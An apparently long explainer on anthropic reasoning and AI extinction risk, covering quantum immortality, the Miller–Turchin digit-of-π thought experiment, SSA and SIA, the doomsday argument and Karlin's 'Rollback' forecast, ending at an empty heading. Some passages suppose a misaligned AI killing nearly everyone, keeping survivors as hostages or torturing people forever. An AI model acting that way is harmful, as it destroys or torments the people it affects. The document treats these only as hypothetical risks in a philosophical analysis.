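# Surviving branches and AI risk: whether observers should expect to find hard problems solved by luck

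## Survival, branching worlds and selection effects

Anthropic reasoning is the study of how to draw conclusions from evidence that only a living observer could have gathered. Cosmologists and philosophers developed it for questions such as why the universe suits life. More recently, a few writers have applied it to artificial intelligence. Suppose AI kills everyone in most possible futures, and humanity survives in a few. Only the people in those few will look back. Should someone alive today expect to die, because most futures end that way, or expect to be one of the survivors? And will the survivors find that they were lucky, or that the danger was small all along?

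In *Quantum Immortality*, Miller and Turchin pose roughly this question, asking whether a person who is sure of surviving can bet today that the danger is small. They do not assume that AI is harmless. In *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me*, Miller calls himself a "doomer", slang for someone who expects AI to end in disaster.

People who expect an AI catastrophe argue that companies are building systems that may come to outperform humans at nearly everything, and that such a system could kill everyone or take control for good if it had the wrong aims. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers or users intend. Solving it would mean having methods that still work when the system is more capable than the people checking it.

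### Branches and their weight

Much of the argument takes its picture of the ways the future could go from physics. Quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and light, mostly predicts probabilities. If a single particle of light hits a half-silvered mirror, the theory gives a 50 percent chance that it passes through and a 50 percent chance that it bounces off. On the traditional reading, one of the two happens at random. The many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, removes the randomness. Both outcomes happen, each in its own branch, and anyone watching the mirror also splits into one person who saw the light pass through and another who saw it bounce off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) adds that a branch has a single past but many futures, so no one future person is the real you.

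Each branch has a weight, which is the squared magnitude of the amplitude the theory assigns to its outcome. When a branch divides, the weights of the new branches add up to the weight of the old one. The Born rule treats weight as probability, so if outcome A has weight 2/3 and outcome B has weight 1/3, an observer should expect A two times in three. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, shows why counting branches can't replace this rule. If each outcome has one branch and both branches contain equally many people, counting the branches or the people in them gives A a probability of 1/2, which contradicts quantum mechanics.

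If everything happens anyway, it is unclear what "probability" can mean. One answer uses a thought experiment. An experimenter takes a sleeping pill, and assistants carry the sleeper to room A or room B depending on a quantum measurement. On waking, with eyes still shut, the experimenter is in a definite room but does not know which, and a probability can measure that ignorance. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the size of the probability is set by a postulate that your probability for an outcome should be proportional to the total weight of the worlds that contain it. Others have tried to derive the rule. David Deutsch started from the theory of rational choice, while Carroll, in *Why Probability in Quantum Mechanics is Given by the Wave Function Squared*, reports an attempt with Charles Sebens that starts from an observer's uncertainty about which branch they are on. Adlam and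 Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, argue that for structural reasons no approach of any kind can work. If they are right, the many-worlds interpretation loses its connection to the odds that experimenters measure, and talk of "most branches" loses its meaning.

Someone who accepts the Born rule and cares about future branches in proportion to their weight will behave almost exactly like someone who believes in ordinary chance. For both, lotteries are bad bets and seat belts are worth wearing. Many-worlds might change what a person should expect only for outcomes that leave nobody to experience them.

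### The quantum gun

Tegmark (1997), in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, described a gun that measures a particle each time the trigger is pulled. The measurement has two equally weighted outcomes, one that fires a bullet and one that makes only a click. The experimenter first puts a sandbag in front of the barrel and has her assistant pull the trigger ten times, and she hears a random run of bangs and clicks. She then puts her own head in front of the barrel and asks her assistant to pull the trigger ten more times.

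Each pull halves the total weight of the branches in which she is alive. After ten pulls those branches hold 1/1,024 of the original weight, and in nearly all the others her assistant sees that she is dead. But Tegmark argued that she should expect with certainty to hear ten clicks, because exactly one observer has experiences both before and after each pull, and that observer heard a click. The argument also requires the gun to fire within about a hundredth of a second of the measurement, before she could notice anything, since a slower gun would leave branches in which she is alive but dying.

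Taken to its limit, the argument implies quantum immortality, the claim that one should always expect to experience survival because some branch always contains a living successor. *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (2009) rejects this inference and calls it the quantum suicide fallacy. In its set-up, each new branch has half the weight of the trunk, and only one contains a copy of the experimenter. Both sides agree on which branches exist and how much each weighs, but they disagree on whether to count the branches without her when working out what she should expect.

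### Settled facts and branch luck

A person who gives AI a 90 percent chance of killing everyone could mean that 90 percent of the branch weight ahead of us ends in extinction. Or they could mean that they are 90 percent sure of something that holds in every branch, such as that alignment is too hard for anyone to solve in time. In that case, either nearly every branch ends in extinction or hardly any does, and the 90 percent reflects only the person's uncertainty about which.

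A settled fact is something unknown to us but the same in every branch. The clearest example is an unfamiliar digit of π, and Miller and Turchin build their main thought experiment on a guess at one. Branch luck is an outcome that differs between branches, such as a coin toss decided by a quantum event. Their AI examples include both kinds. They note that if alignment is easy, it is easy for any civilization, which makes its difficulty a settled fact. A war over Taiwan that wrecks chip factories and slows AI down is branch luck, because it would happen in some branches and not in others.

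The line between what future branches share and what varies among them moves with time. A chip shortage that has already begun is in the past of every future branch, no matter how much luck went into starting it. Many things are also hard to classify. For example, whether a research team finds a solution depends partly on the problem and partly on who happened to talk to whom.

Branching can help someone survive only if the outcome they depend on differs between branches. If they need ten quantum coins to all land heads, they survive in some branch, with a weight of 1/1,024. But if they need a wrong guess about π to be right, they survive in none, because the guess is wrong in every branch.

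### What a filter does to evidence

You catch a hundred fish and every one is longer than six inches. Whether this shows that the pond has no small fish depends on the net. Bostrom, who took the example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington, uses it to introduce selection effects, and Bayes' rule makes the point exact. In its odds form, for two hypotheses A and B and a piece of evidence E, the rule is:

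P(A given E) / P(B given E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E given A) / P(E given B)

Suppose a net brings up a hundred fish, all of them large. Let A be the hypothesis that there are no small fish, and B the hypothesis that half the fish are small. The odds of A against B after seeing the catch equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the catch's probability under A to its probability under B. If small fish slip through the net, both hypotheses predict a catch of only large fish, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If the net holds fish of every size, the catch has a probability of about 1 in 2^100 under B, so it is almost conclusive evidence for A.

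An observation selection effect is a bias or constraint that arises because only some situations contain anyone to observe them. One proposed example is the anthropic shadow, a supposed gap in the historical record where catastrophes fatal to observers would have appeared.

### Drawing yourself at random

The fish example needs only a net and a count, but the reasoning gets harder when the rival hypotheses differ in how many observers exist. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether the whole world contains one person (heads) or a thousand (tails). You wake up knowing the set-up but not the result. How probable is tails?

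Miller and Turchin use a version of a case that goes back to Bostrom, in which a fair coin toss creates one person on heads and a thousand on tails. If you wake up as one of these people, the probability you should give to tails depends on which of two rules you use. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is to reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers in your world who belong to a chosen class. Both worlds contain someone, so waking up doesn't favor either, and the probability of tails stays at 1/2. The self-indication assumption (SIA) is to reason as if you were drawn at random from all possible observers, so worlds with more observers start out more probable. A thousand of the 1,001 possible people live in the tails world, so the probability of tails is 1,000/1,001.

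Now suppose everyone is numbered from 1, and you learn that your number is 1. The only person in the heads world was certain to have that number, while a random person in the tails world had a one in a thousand chance of having it. By Bayes' theorem, learning your number multiplies the odds of heads by 1,000, whichever rule you began with.

| Rule | Probability of tails on waking | After learning your number is 1 |
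|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 1/1,001 |
| SIA | 1,000/1,001 | 1/2 |

Both assumptions have uncomfortable consequences. Under SIA, merely existing almost proves that the world is crowded. Under SSA, having a low number almost proves that hardly anyone else will ever exist, even though the coin was fair. Bostrom argues against SIA and treats SSA as a first approximation.

SSA also depends awkwardly on the chosen class, which philosophers call the reference class. Bostrom imagines a coin toss in which a man is placed in Room 1 however the coin lands, and something else is placed in Room 2 if it lands heads. You learn that you are in Room 1. If heads would have meant another man in Room 2, SSA lowers the probability of heads to 1/3, because on heads you might have been him. If it would have meant a rock, the probability stays at 1/2. Bostrom's list of hard cases between men and rocks includes chimpanzees,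 people who have never thought about the problem, and superintelligent computers.

Garisto (2020), in *How to Select Observers*, traces much of the disagreement to how the observer is selected. Suppose a prison has one block of two numbered cells and one block of six, all full, and you are in one of the eight cells, with the number 2 on your door. Each block has one cell with that number, so the chance that you are in the small block is 1/2. Suppose instead that someone picks at random between an urn of two numbered balls and an urn of six, then draws number 2. The small urn yields that ball half the time and the large urn one time in six, so the small urn is three times as likely to be the source, with a probability of 3/4. The answers differ, even though the totals are the same, because picking an urn first rules out every ball in the other urn.

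In the coin case, SSA works like the urns, picking one world and then one person inside it, whereas SIA treats every possible person as an inmate of one big prison. Garisto calls SIA a "kludge factor" because it applies the same weighting however the selection happened. For AI, it therefore matters whether survival depends on branch luck or on a settled fact. If it depends on branch luck, the branches with survivors and those without all exist, as both cellblocks do, though they must be weighted as well as counted. If it depends on how hard alignment is, only one answer is real, and the case looks more like the urns.

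### Three questions about survival

Arguments on this subject often slide between three questions without marking the change.

Survivors will see that they survived, along with some history that led there. Every living version of the quantum gun's experimenter, for example, has heard ten clicks. Nobody disputes this, but we can't infer from it how much weight the survivors have.

There is a real dispute about what someone should expect beforehand. O'Brien (2025), in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, splits this into two questions. The first, "What should I expect to happen?", covers every branch, and the Born rule gives the experimenter a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of dying. The second, "In which future should I expect to find myself?", can be read as applying only to branches that contain a successor, in which case the experimenter should expect ten clicks. O'Brien thinks much of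 the dispute comes from confusing the two questions, and that the remaining disagreement is about which one it is rational to care about. This diagnosis seems right, but it doesn't make the practical choice any easier.

Suppose the experimenter has heard her ten clicks and wonders what they show about many-worlds. Tegmark and the philosopher David Papineau disagree only about how probable her evidence is if many-worlds is true. By Tegmark's reasoning, the clicks were certain under many-worlds but had a 1 in 1,024 chance in a single random history, so the odds shift towards many-worlds by a factor of 1,024. Papineau, in O'Brien's account, replies that her evidence is that she in particular survived, which is no likelier under many-worlds than under any other interpretation. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and she has learned nothing about physics.

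A person can answer these questions in different ways without contradiction. A character in the fictional *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* does so: "quantum immortality explains how you got here, but doesn't help you save the future." The common mistake is to infer "I should expect to see our world make it" from "every survivor will see a world that made it". That inference also requires the premise that branches with nobody in them are left out of the calculation.

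Miller and Turchin take seriously the premise that someone is bound to survive, and conclude that such a person should expect to owe it to luck or to a danger that was small from the start. Karlin, in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, argues from the number of observers that we are more likely to be in a world that survives, because the inhabitants of such worlds go on to remember or simulate their past. Researchers who study evolution point out that intelligent observers will always find that the steps that produced them have already happened, however improbable those steps were. Some writers hold that a record of survival can hide danger, since nobody could have recorded the alternative, while others treat the record as ordinary evidence of safety. Critics of quantum immortality give a branch in which one dies its full weight, like any other bad outcome. Some hold that most people who look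 back will be alive to do so because somebody worked on the problem and solved it.

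## The view that we should expect to survive by luck or because the problem is easy

Miller and Turchin think quantum immortality has a high chance of being true, though others dispute this. If it is true, you are bound to survive whatever AI does. You could survive because the danger was small all along or because something very improbable prevented it. Miller proposed a thought experiment that assigns exact odds to each explanation.

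### A digit of π and seven coins

Before going to sleep, you guess the tenth digit of π, which you don't know. During the night someone tosses seven coins, and quantum events decide how they land. Someone then kills you in your sleep unless your guess was right or all seven coins landed heads. The guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and the coins have a 1 in 128 chance of all landing heads.

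Now suppose you are certain that you will wake up. One way to work out what will have saved you is to count survivors by weight. If the guess is right, you survive in every branch, which contributes 0.1. If it is wrong, you survive only in the branches where every coin lands heads, which contributes 0.9/128, or about 0.007. The share of survivors who guessed right is therefore:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/128) ≈ 0.934

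A commenter under the post did this calculation and described how to check it by playing the game many times and having other people look up the digit whenever a player wakes. About 10 percent of all guesses will be right, but among survivors the figure will be about 93 percent.

Being 93 percent sure is reasonable after you wake up, because a person who guessed wrong usually dies, so waking up is evidence that you guessed right. But if you already know before going to sleep that you will wake up, and what you will believe when you do, it seems you should believe it now. You would then go to sleep 93 percent sure of a digit you picked at random, which Miller and Turchin find nonsensical. The guess concerns a settled fact, so a guarantee that some branch contains you can't make the guess more likely to be right.

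The alternative is to follow one person through the night. If your guess is wrong, which has a 90 percent chance, only the coins can save you, and quantum immortality ensures that you will find that they did. If your guess is right, which has a 10 percent chance, the coins don't matter. So your confidence in the guess stays at 10 percent, and you should expect the coins to be what saves you. The improbability of seven heads makes no difference, because if you guessed wrong, you have almost no other branch to wake up in. One commenter suggested that the execution might fail, but Turchin replied that seven heads would be far more probable than that.

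| Method | Chance that the guess is right | Chance that only the coins saved you |
|---|---|---|
| Counting survivors | 93.4% | 6.6% |
| Following the path | 10% | 90% |

Bayes' rule gives both answers, depending on how likely you think waking is. The odds that the guess is right start at 1 to 9. Someone counting survivors treats waking as 128 times as likely after a right guess as after a wrong one, which moves the odds to 128 to 9. Someone following the path treats waking as certain either way, so the odds stay at 1 to 9.

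### Which survivors count as you

The two methods rest on different assumptions about personal identity. Counting survivors assumes what Turchin calls a state-dependent view, on which a future person is you if they have the right kind of mind, however that mind came to exist. You should then expect to be a typical member of the pool of all such people. The other method assumes a path-dependent view, on which a future person is you only if a continuous history connects the two of you. If your guess is wrong, everyone connected to you in this way has the same wrong guess, and it doesn't matter how many people who guessed right are alive elsewhere.

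Turchin defends the pooled answer with a bet. Ten otherwise identical people each guess a different digit. The one who is right survives in every branch, while each of the other nine survives with a weight of 1/128. Any of the ten can therefore reasonably bet that, if they wake up, they guessed right. The right guesser outweighs the other nine together by about 14 to 1. Turchin's own comparison, 1/10 against 10/128, makes the odds look close because it compares an average over the ten people with a total. If ten coins were used instead of seven, as Turchin suggests, right guessers would make up 99 percent of the survivors.

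This is awkward for anyone who follows the path. They were certain to wake, so they learn nothing by waking and should still give their guess a 10 percent chance of being right. They would then be willing to bet nine dollars to win one that the guess was wrong, and 93 percent of survivors would lose that bet. To avoid it, they would have to raise that chance from 10 percent to 93 percent on waking, despite having learned nothing. The commenter who did the calculation accepted this jump as counterintuitive but unavoidable.

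Turchin has a different worry about the path-dependent view. Suppose a machine copies you and then copies the copy. On this view, you have a 1/2 chance of being the original and a 1/4 chance of being each copy. A visitor who meets the three people can't tell them apart and would give each 1/3. If the machine makes ten copies in a chain, your chance of being the last is only 1 in 1,024. Turchin calls this a hidden variable, since nothing about the people's present state would reveal it, and thinks it would require some carrier of identity beyond the information in a mind.

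Another commenter saw nothing mysterious here. Suppose a coin toss decides whether you draw from a bag with one red ball or a bag with a thousand blue ones. The chance of red is 1/2, and nobody insists that every ball should be equally likely. How each copy came about is an ordinary physical fact, just like which bag a ball came from. That seems a good answer to Turchin's worry, though it doesn't address the losing bet.

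Identity also determines whether you are certain to survive. In *Forever and Again*, Turchin (2018) used the name "multiverse immortality" for any guarantee of survival that comes from reality being very large. The guarantee could come from quantum branching, or from a universe so big that exact copies of you exist by chance in regions too far away ever to affect you.

| What makes a future person you | Many-worlds is true | The universe is vast, with distant copies | Only the visible universe exists |
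|---|---|---|---|
| Having the same information in their mind | Survival certain | Survival certain | Not certain |
| A continuous causal link to you | Survival certain | Not certain | Not certain |

Turchin did not know which row or column is correct. He suggested a 50% chance that some form of multiverse immortality is true, but called such estimates arbitrary.

In the later post, Miller and Turchin classify quantum immortality as path-dependent and survival through distant copies as state-dependent. If they are right, what you should expect depends on why you are confident of surviving. Someone who trusts in quantum branching should expect the coins to save them, while someone who trusts in distant copies should expect to have guessed right.

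### From the digit to AI

In Miller's example, an AI doomer assigns a 10 percent chance to being wrong about the danger and a 1 in 128 chance to humanity getting extremely lucky. Suppose that luck differs between branches but the size of the danger does not. The danger then corresponds to the digit and luck to the coins, and the two methods give the same answers as before. Counting survivors places 93 percent of them in a world where the doomers were wrong. Following the path leaves a 90 percent chance that the danger is real, so luck is the likely explanation for survival.

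Neither answer makes survival more common. The expected weight of the branches with survivors is 10.7 percent under both methods, and AI kills everyone in the other 89.3 percent. The methods disagree only about whether survivors should expect to have survived by luck or because the problem was easy.

The 93 percent also depends heavily on the starting numbers, as the same formula shows with other values:

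| Chance that the danger is small | Chance of survival if the danger is real | Small danger, counting survivors | Small danger, following the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 128 | 93% | 10% |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 53% | 10% |
| 1% | 1 in 128 | 56% | 1% |
| 1% | 1 in 10 | 9% | 1% |

A doomer who is 99 percent sure the danger is real and gives humanity a 1 in 10 chance of surviving it should expect luck under either method. The second column also has to include every way of surviving a real danger, including any chance that people solve alignment through hard work, which Miller's set-up leaves out.

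The comparison with π has another weakness. All ten guessers in Turchin's betting argument exist, so a survivor can wonder which one they are, but if alignment is equally hard everywhere, there are no other Earths where it is easy. If you reason with SSA and take survivors as your reference class, surviving gives you no evidence about whether alignment is easy or hard, since some branch contains survivors either way, and the chance that the danger is small stays at 10 percent. To reach 93 percent, you need something like SIA, which favors worlds with more observers.

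Turchin recognizes this. He compares expecting AI danger to be small to a thought experiment in which a coin toss creates either one person or a thousand, and says this expectation requires treating your own existence as evidence that a thousand were created. He also calls it a much stronger claim than that you will be lucky within your own timeline. So the optimistic reading of the argument needs an assumption about observers that does not follow from many-worlds.

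### Giving up on the estimate

Miller and Turchin see three possible responses to the puzzle: give up on estimating what will have saved you, accept the Bayesian answer of 93 percent, or suppose that events that help you survive can show up in advance. In the journal version, Turchin and Miller (2025) conclude that an AI doomer who believes in quantum immortality has to reject or go beyond simple Bayesian reasoning about the likely cause of survival.

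Giving up on the estimate and ignoring quantum immortality are quite different, though the post presents them as a single option. Someone who ignores quantum immortality can answer every question about the night. The guess has a 10 percent chance of being right, the sleeper has a 10.7 percent chance of waking, and a sleeper who wakes has a 93.4 percent chance of having guessed right. The puzzle arises only for someone who insists that they are certain to wake.

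Giving up would have practical drawbacks, and Miller and Turchin's first example is reputation. Someone might be willing to support the AI doomers in public only if posterity will think it wise. Future generations will see that the doomers were right if humanity survives by amazing luck, but will think them foolish if the danger was small. Nobody will be around to judge in the branches where AI kills everyone, so the decision depends on which kind of survival is more likely. A status-seeker who accepts a 93 percent probability that the danger was small has reason to keep quiet. Casting doubt on that figure might win the doomers some status-conscious allies.

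Investment works in a similar way. Miller and Turchin suggest that if the doomers are wrong, it is most likely because they overestimate AI, which might reach only human level in several vital areas. If the doomers are right, AI will become much more powerful in the short run. Shares in a company that depends heavily on AI, such as Microsoft, would then do best in worlds where the doomers were right and humanity survived by luck. Long-term investors can spend their money only if humanity survives, so they need to know how likely such a world is, given that humanity survives.

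For example, suppose AI shares grow tenfold if luck saves us and double if the danger was small, while another investment grows fourfold either way. An investor who counts survivors expects AI shares to multiply their money by about 2.5, so they buy the other investment. An investor who follows the path expects AI shares to multiply their money by 9.2, so they buy AI shares.

Someone who has never heard of quantum immortality would make the same choice as the investor who counts survivors. A selfish investor has no use for money after death, so they already ignore the outcomes in which everyone dies and weigh the rest by their ordinary probabilities. Believing that survival is guaranteed changes the portfolio only for someone who also follows the path.

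### Accepting the Bayesian answer

If you accept the 93 percent, you accept that you can learn about π from being sure you will wake up. The same reasoning applies to every unknown fact that would help you live longer. In Turchin's example, one theory is that aging is a program, which medicine could stop by finding the right switch. Another is that the body fails through many separate mechanisms, which would be extremely hard to fight. If you are going to live for ten thousand years, the reasoning in the π example implies that you should expect the first theory to be true.

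Turchin uses the term "transcendental advantage" for the idea that all unknown factors might favor an observer's survival. Such an observer would expect to find that mind uploading is close, that AI doom is false, and that they will eventually merge with an AI that never dies. He admits that this may sound absurd, and these conclusions are a reason to doubt the method. Biologists can find out how aging works by studying it, and your confidence that you will survive has no bearing on what they will find.

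An earlier version of the reasoning has the same problem. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Turchin supposed in 2018 that it has a 0.1 percent chance of working, and that a person has a one in a million chance of living until 2100 without it. Among the timelines in which that person is alive in 2100, those where cryonics worked would outnumber the rest by 1,000 to 1. He concluded that multiverse immortality raises the chance of cryonics working, however small, to the chance that multiverse immortality is true, which he put at 50 percent.

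That is reasonable if the 0.1 percent comes from luck that differs between branches, such as whether a particular freezer keeps running. But if freezing destroys whatever in the brain makes you who you are, it does so in every branch. Much of the doubt about cryonics is about whether freezing does this. Being sure that you will survive doesn't show that frozen brains are recoverable, just as it doesn't show that you know a digit of π.

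### Help that arrives early

Miller and Turchin think the remaining response deserves serious attention, largely because they find the other two unsatisfactory. They define a future anthropic shadow as evidence, available now, that you will survive a coming catastrophe through quantum immortality. The original anthropic shadow concerned past catastrophes. In the future version, events that will help you survive have already started to happen.

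The writer gwern suggested that a war over Taiwan would cause a shortage of computer hardware and pause AI development around the world. Other commentators linked such events to survival. Miller and Turchin quote a social media post that lists a shortage of graphics chips caused by cryptocurrency miners, supply chains disrupted by a pandemic, and a war that destroys chip factories. The argument is that if AI needs a great deal of computing power before it can kill everyone, you are more likely to find yourself in a world where such events make computing expensive. But Miller and Turchin also noted that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, seemed set to produce three million of one leading model in 2024, which casts doubt on whether chips have in fact been scarce.

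Turchin distinguishes two kinds of advance sign of survival. The first, such as a war or a shortage, would be a matter of branch luck. The second would appear if the danger is small in every branch, so that survival doesn't depend on such luck. For example, AI might show diminishing returns, or an alignment method might work better than anyone expected. Turchin calls this second kind a logical anthropic shadow and says that both kinds could occur together if the danger is small but real.

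The difficulty is that a war over Taiwan could come years before AI was able to kill anyone, so people in the branches without a war would be alive to notice that it hadn't happened. In the π example, nobody is awake between the coin toss and the killing. Suppose war breaks out in 20 percent of branches by weight, and that humanity survives in half of those branches but in only 5 percent of the peaceful ones. Of the eventual survivors, 71 percent will have a war in their past. But next year, before the catastrophe, people will be alive in all of the branches, and only 20 percent of those branches by weight will be at war.

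The claim that most survivors will remember a war doesn't imply that I should expect to see one soon. Guaranteed survival doesn't change this, because a person in a peaceful branch also has some successor who survives, perhaps through stranger luck later on. As one commenter argued, quantum immortality would make a difference only at the moment of death. Miller and Turchin concede that they haven't shown how the weight of surviving branches could affect what people observe earlier.

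Turchin suggests that you should think of yourself as drawn at random from whole timelines, with longer and more populous timelines more likely. He explains this using the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget it, and wake her again on Tuesday. Many people think that when she wakes she should give tails a probability of 2/3, because two of the three possible awakenings follow tails. They think she should return to 1/2 if she then learns that it is Monday, but under Turchin's proposal she would stay at 2/3. In the same way, you would keep favoring worlds with a long future even though you know you live at an early date.

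The obvious objection, which a commenter raised with Turchin, is that she would lose money. Suppose that every time she learns it is Monday, she pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the coin landed tails. If she gives tails a probability of 2/3, she will expect a profit, but a fair coin lands tails only half the time, so she loses 10 cents a game on average. This seems to rule out the proposal as a guide to what will happen.

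Even if the proposal worked, it would not obviously favor a war over Taiwan. Karlin's essay expects a war or another disaster to set AI back by years or decades. In a comment on the essay, Turchin considered what would follow if each of us is a random sample from all moments of experience. The war would then have to lead to a world that had far more observers than existed before it but still lacked advanced AI. A five-year delay would not be enough. Turchin thought it would take about 1,000 years at roughly our present level of technology, and imagined a world in which drones constantly attack every large computing center and chip factory. By that standard, an ordinary chip shortage shouldn't count as a future anthropic shadow.

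### What a genie could tell you

One commenter thought the subject needed no special theory, because updating on quantum immortality would be ordinary conditioning on a fact about the future. The commenter imagined a genie telling a trader on a prediction market, where people buy contracts that pay out if some event happens, that the trader will become immortal. If the trader should then buy contracts on a war over Taiwan, the commenter argued, the trader should do the same on learning that quantum immortality is true.

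If a truthful genie told you at bedtime that you would wake up, you could immediately raise your confidence in your guess to 93 percent, because the genie would have said no to nearly everyone who guessed wrong. In the war example, someone who learned from the genie that they would survive could raise their estimate of the chance of war from 20 percent to 71 percent, years in advance. This doesn't require anything to travel back in time, because the trader has learned something about the future, as anyone who reads a reliable weather forecast does.

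But learning that quantum immortality is true would tell the trader less than the genie's answer does. The genie's yes is evidence because the answer could have been no. Quantum immortality guarantees a surviving successor whether the guess was right or wrong, and whether or not there is a war, so the trader can't use it to tell these cases apart. Only someone who counts survivors and treats being one of them as new evidence would get the same numbers as from the genie's answer.

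Turchin called the comment a good summary but doubted that it extended to easy alignment. The commenter replied with Bayes' rule:

P(alignment is easy given I will be immortal) = P(alignment is easy) × P(I will be immortal given alignment is easy) / P(I will be immortal)

Turchin answered that you would have to update a second time, on your present age and on the fact that life-extension technology does not exist yet, and that this would normally cancel the first update. With a genie, nothing cancels the first update, because the trader knew both facts before asking. A better reply would have been that, for a believer in quantum immortality, the probability of being immortal is 1 whether alignment is easy or hard. The fraction in the formula is then also 1, so the probability that alignment is easy does not change.

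The commenter therefore seems right about the method but wrong that the two cases match. This also weakens the journal article's claim that believers have to go beyond simple Bayesian reasoning. Bayes' rule works for the night of the seven coins, provided you specify whether you have learned that a particular person woke up or only that somebody was bound to wake up.

### Surviving alone

The argument so far treats your survival and humanity's as the same event, which is right if AI kills either everyone or nobody. In 2018, Turchin gave the example of a submarine. If it collapses underwater, it will probably kill everyone on board, so a crew member who is certain to survive can also expect the submarine to stay intact. But most disasters kill only some people. In a pandemic or an asteroid strike, he wrote, a person whose survival is guaranteed might be the only one left, and would be unlikely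 to restart civilization alone.

In October 2025 Turchin applied this to AI. An AI might kill nearly everyone but fail to kill you, leaving you in the ruins with perhaps a few others. It might keep you as a hostage, an experimental subject, or something to bargain with if it ever meets aliens. It might preserve a large group of people to torture them, an example of an s-risk, which is a risk of suffering on an enormous scale. Turchin also lists kinder possibilities, such as being rescued by aliens, waking up to find that it was all a simulation, or becoming part of the AI.

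Turchin thinks you are more likely to be in a large group of survivors than a small one, because a large group has more people in it, and suggests you might see around half of humanity survive the initial catastrophe. That figure depends on how deadly such catastrophes tend to be. If every survival rate from zero to 100% were equally likely beforehand, the average survivor would see two-thirds of people survive. If nearly all AI catastrophes left only a handful alive, a survivor should still expect to be one of a handful. The group could also shrink quickly afterwards. Turchin pictures a world full of killer drones, in which quantum immortality would keep you alive, though probably badly injured.

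How much this should worry a believer depends again on their view of identity. On the state-dependent view, most of the future people who count as you live in worlds where AI is aligned or was never built, so you should mostly expect to be in one of those worlds. On the path-dependent view, if the danger is real, you will have to live through it somehow, and the most likely way may be a grim one. Suppose the outcome where AI spares all of humanity has a weight of one in a million, and the outcome where you live on among scattered survivors has a weight of one in ten thousand. You should then expect the second outcome by 100 to 1. The assumption that makes luck the likely explanation for your survival also makes it more likely that the luck saves you but not humanity as a whole.

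Over very long periods, the prospects could get worse. Turchin pointed out in 2018 that an AI that tortures people forever is very unlikely, but might be one of the most likely ways for anyone to live almost forever in human form. Someone who believes their survival is guaranteed would therefore have more reason to fear such an AI than someone who expects to die.

Turchin also considered a more hopeful possibility, that there is always some timeline where civilization as a whole survives and spreads into space. If so, such timelines would dominate those with a single survivor. He still ranked this as Plan D for coping with global risks, behind preventing a catastrophe, surviving it in refuges, and leaving traces of humanity behind.

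## The view that we probably live in a world with many future people

Another optimistic argument is based on how many people could live in the future. If humanity survives, it could last for millions of years and include far more people than have lived so far, whereas human experience would end in 2030 if AI killed everyone then. Someone who treats their present experience as a random pick from all the experience there will ever be might therefore expect to be in a world that lasts. This argument doesn't depend on quantum mechanics or on a guarantee that any particular person survives.

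### Karlin's forecast

Karlin applied this idea to AI in May 2025. His essay relies on the strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA), which replaces the observers in SSA with observer-moments. An observer-moment is a brief stretch of one observer's experience, such as a second. Under SSSA, you reason as if your present moment were picked at random from all the moments in its reference class. *Forecast for the Next Eon* recommends using observer-moments instead of observers because this offers a single framework for very different kinds of observers.

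Karlin argues that most moments that feel like the 2020s should belong to the history of a surviving world, because survivors go on to remember and simulate their past. He adds that human-level AI is close and dangerous, and that alignment is hard and won't happen by default. If so, few worlds that build AI soon will survive, and most survivors will come from worlds where something stopped them from building it. Karlin therefore thinks we should seriously consider that a catastrophe before the early 2030s will kill many people, but not everyone, and set AI back by years or decades. He calls this a "Rollback".

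A war between the United States and China over Taiwan might delay AI. He guesses that the delay would be about five years if the war were conventional and several decades if it were nuclear. A bioterrorist attack linked to AI might also delay it, by leading the world to treat advanced AI as taboo. Even without the argument from observers, he puts the risk of a US–China war by 2050 at between 10 and 50 percent, and he expects the AI race to raise that risk. The argument would raise his estimate further.

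Even someone who accepts SSSA could reject this forecast. Karlin asks whether AI is like a minefield, which you should cross slowly, or an artillery barrage, which you should run through. If civilization is likely to decline before it gets another chance, waiting could be more dangerous than rushing. Most surviving worlds would then have built AI quickly, and there would be no reason to expect a Rollback. There would also be no reason to expect one if AI turns out to align itself.

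### A billion people or a trillion

Suppose one possible world ends after 1 billion people and another after 1 trillion, and you initially think them equally likely. As with the coin toss that creates one person or a thousand, SIA first makes the odds 1,000 to 1 in favor of the larger world. Learning that you are among the first billion people then brings the odds back to even.

Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, shows that the cancellation is exact for any populations. Let T be the total number of people who ever live in a world, and let your birth rank be your place in the order of births. SIA multiplies the world's starting probability by T. The chance that a random person in that world has your birth rank is 1/T. So, for worlds that last long enough to include you:

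P(world given your birth rank) ∝ P(world) × T × 1/T = P(world)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The size of the future doesn't affect the result, which is whatever risk of disaster you would estimate from ordinary evidence.

SSA does not start with a factor of T, so learning that you are among the first billion leaves the odds at 1,000 to 1 in favor of the smaller world. This is the doomsday argument, developed by the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie. *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom 2001) supposes that there will be either 200 billion humans in total or 200 trillion, and that you are roughly the 60 billionth. If you gave the smaller total a 5 percent probability before considering your position, you should give it 98 percent afterward.

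*Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption* points out that the doomsday argument against a world with many future people becomes much stronger if you treat yourself as a random moment of observation instead of a random observer. For example, if everyone after the first billion lived ten times as long, the odds in favor of the smaller world would be nearly 10,000 to 1.

So the assumption that Karlin names points towards doom. A reply to his essay, *Prediction Markets Have an Anthropic Bias to Deal With*, suggests that he is using something closer to SIA. Under SSSA, you reason as if you were picked from the moments that actually exist, while Karlin describes a pick from all possible moments. This seems right, but SIA doesn't support his conclusion either, because it gives the larger world only even odds once you know you live early.

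### Whether you had to exist

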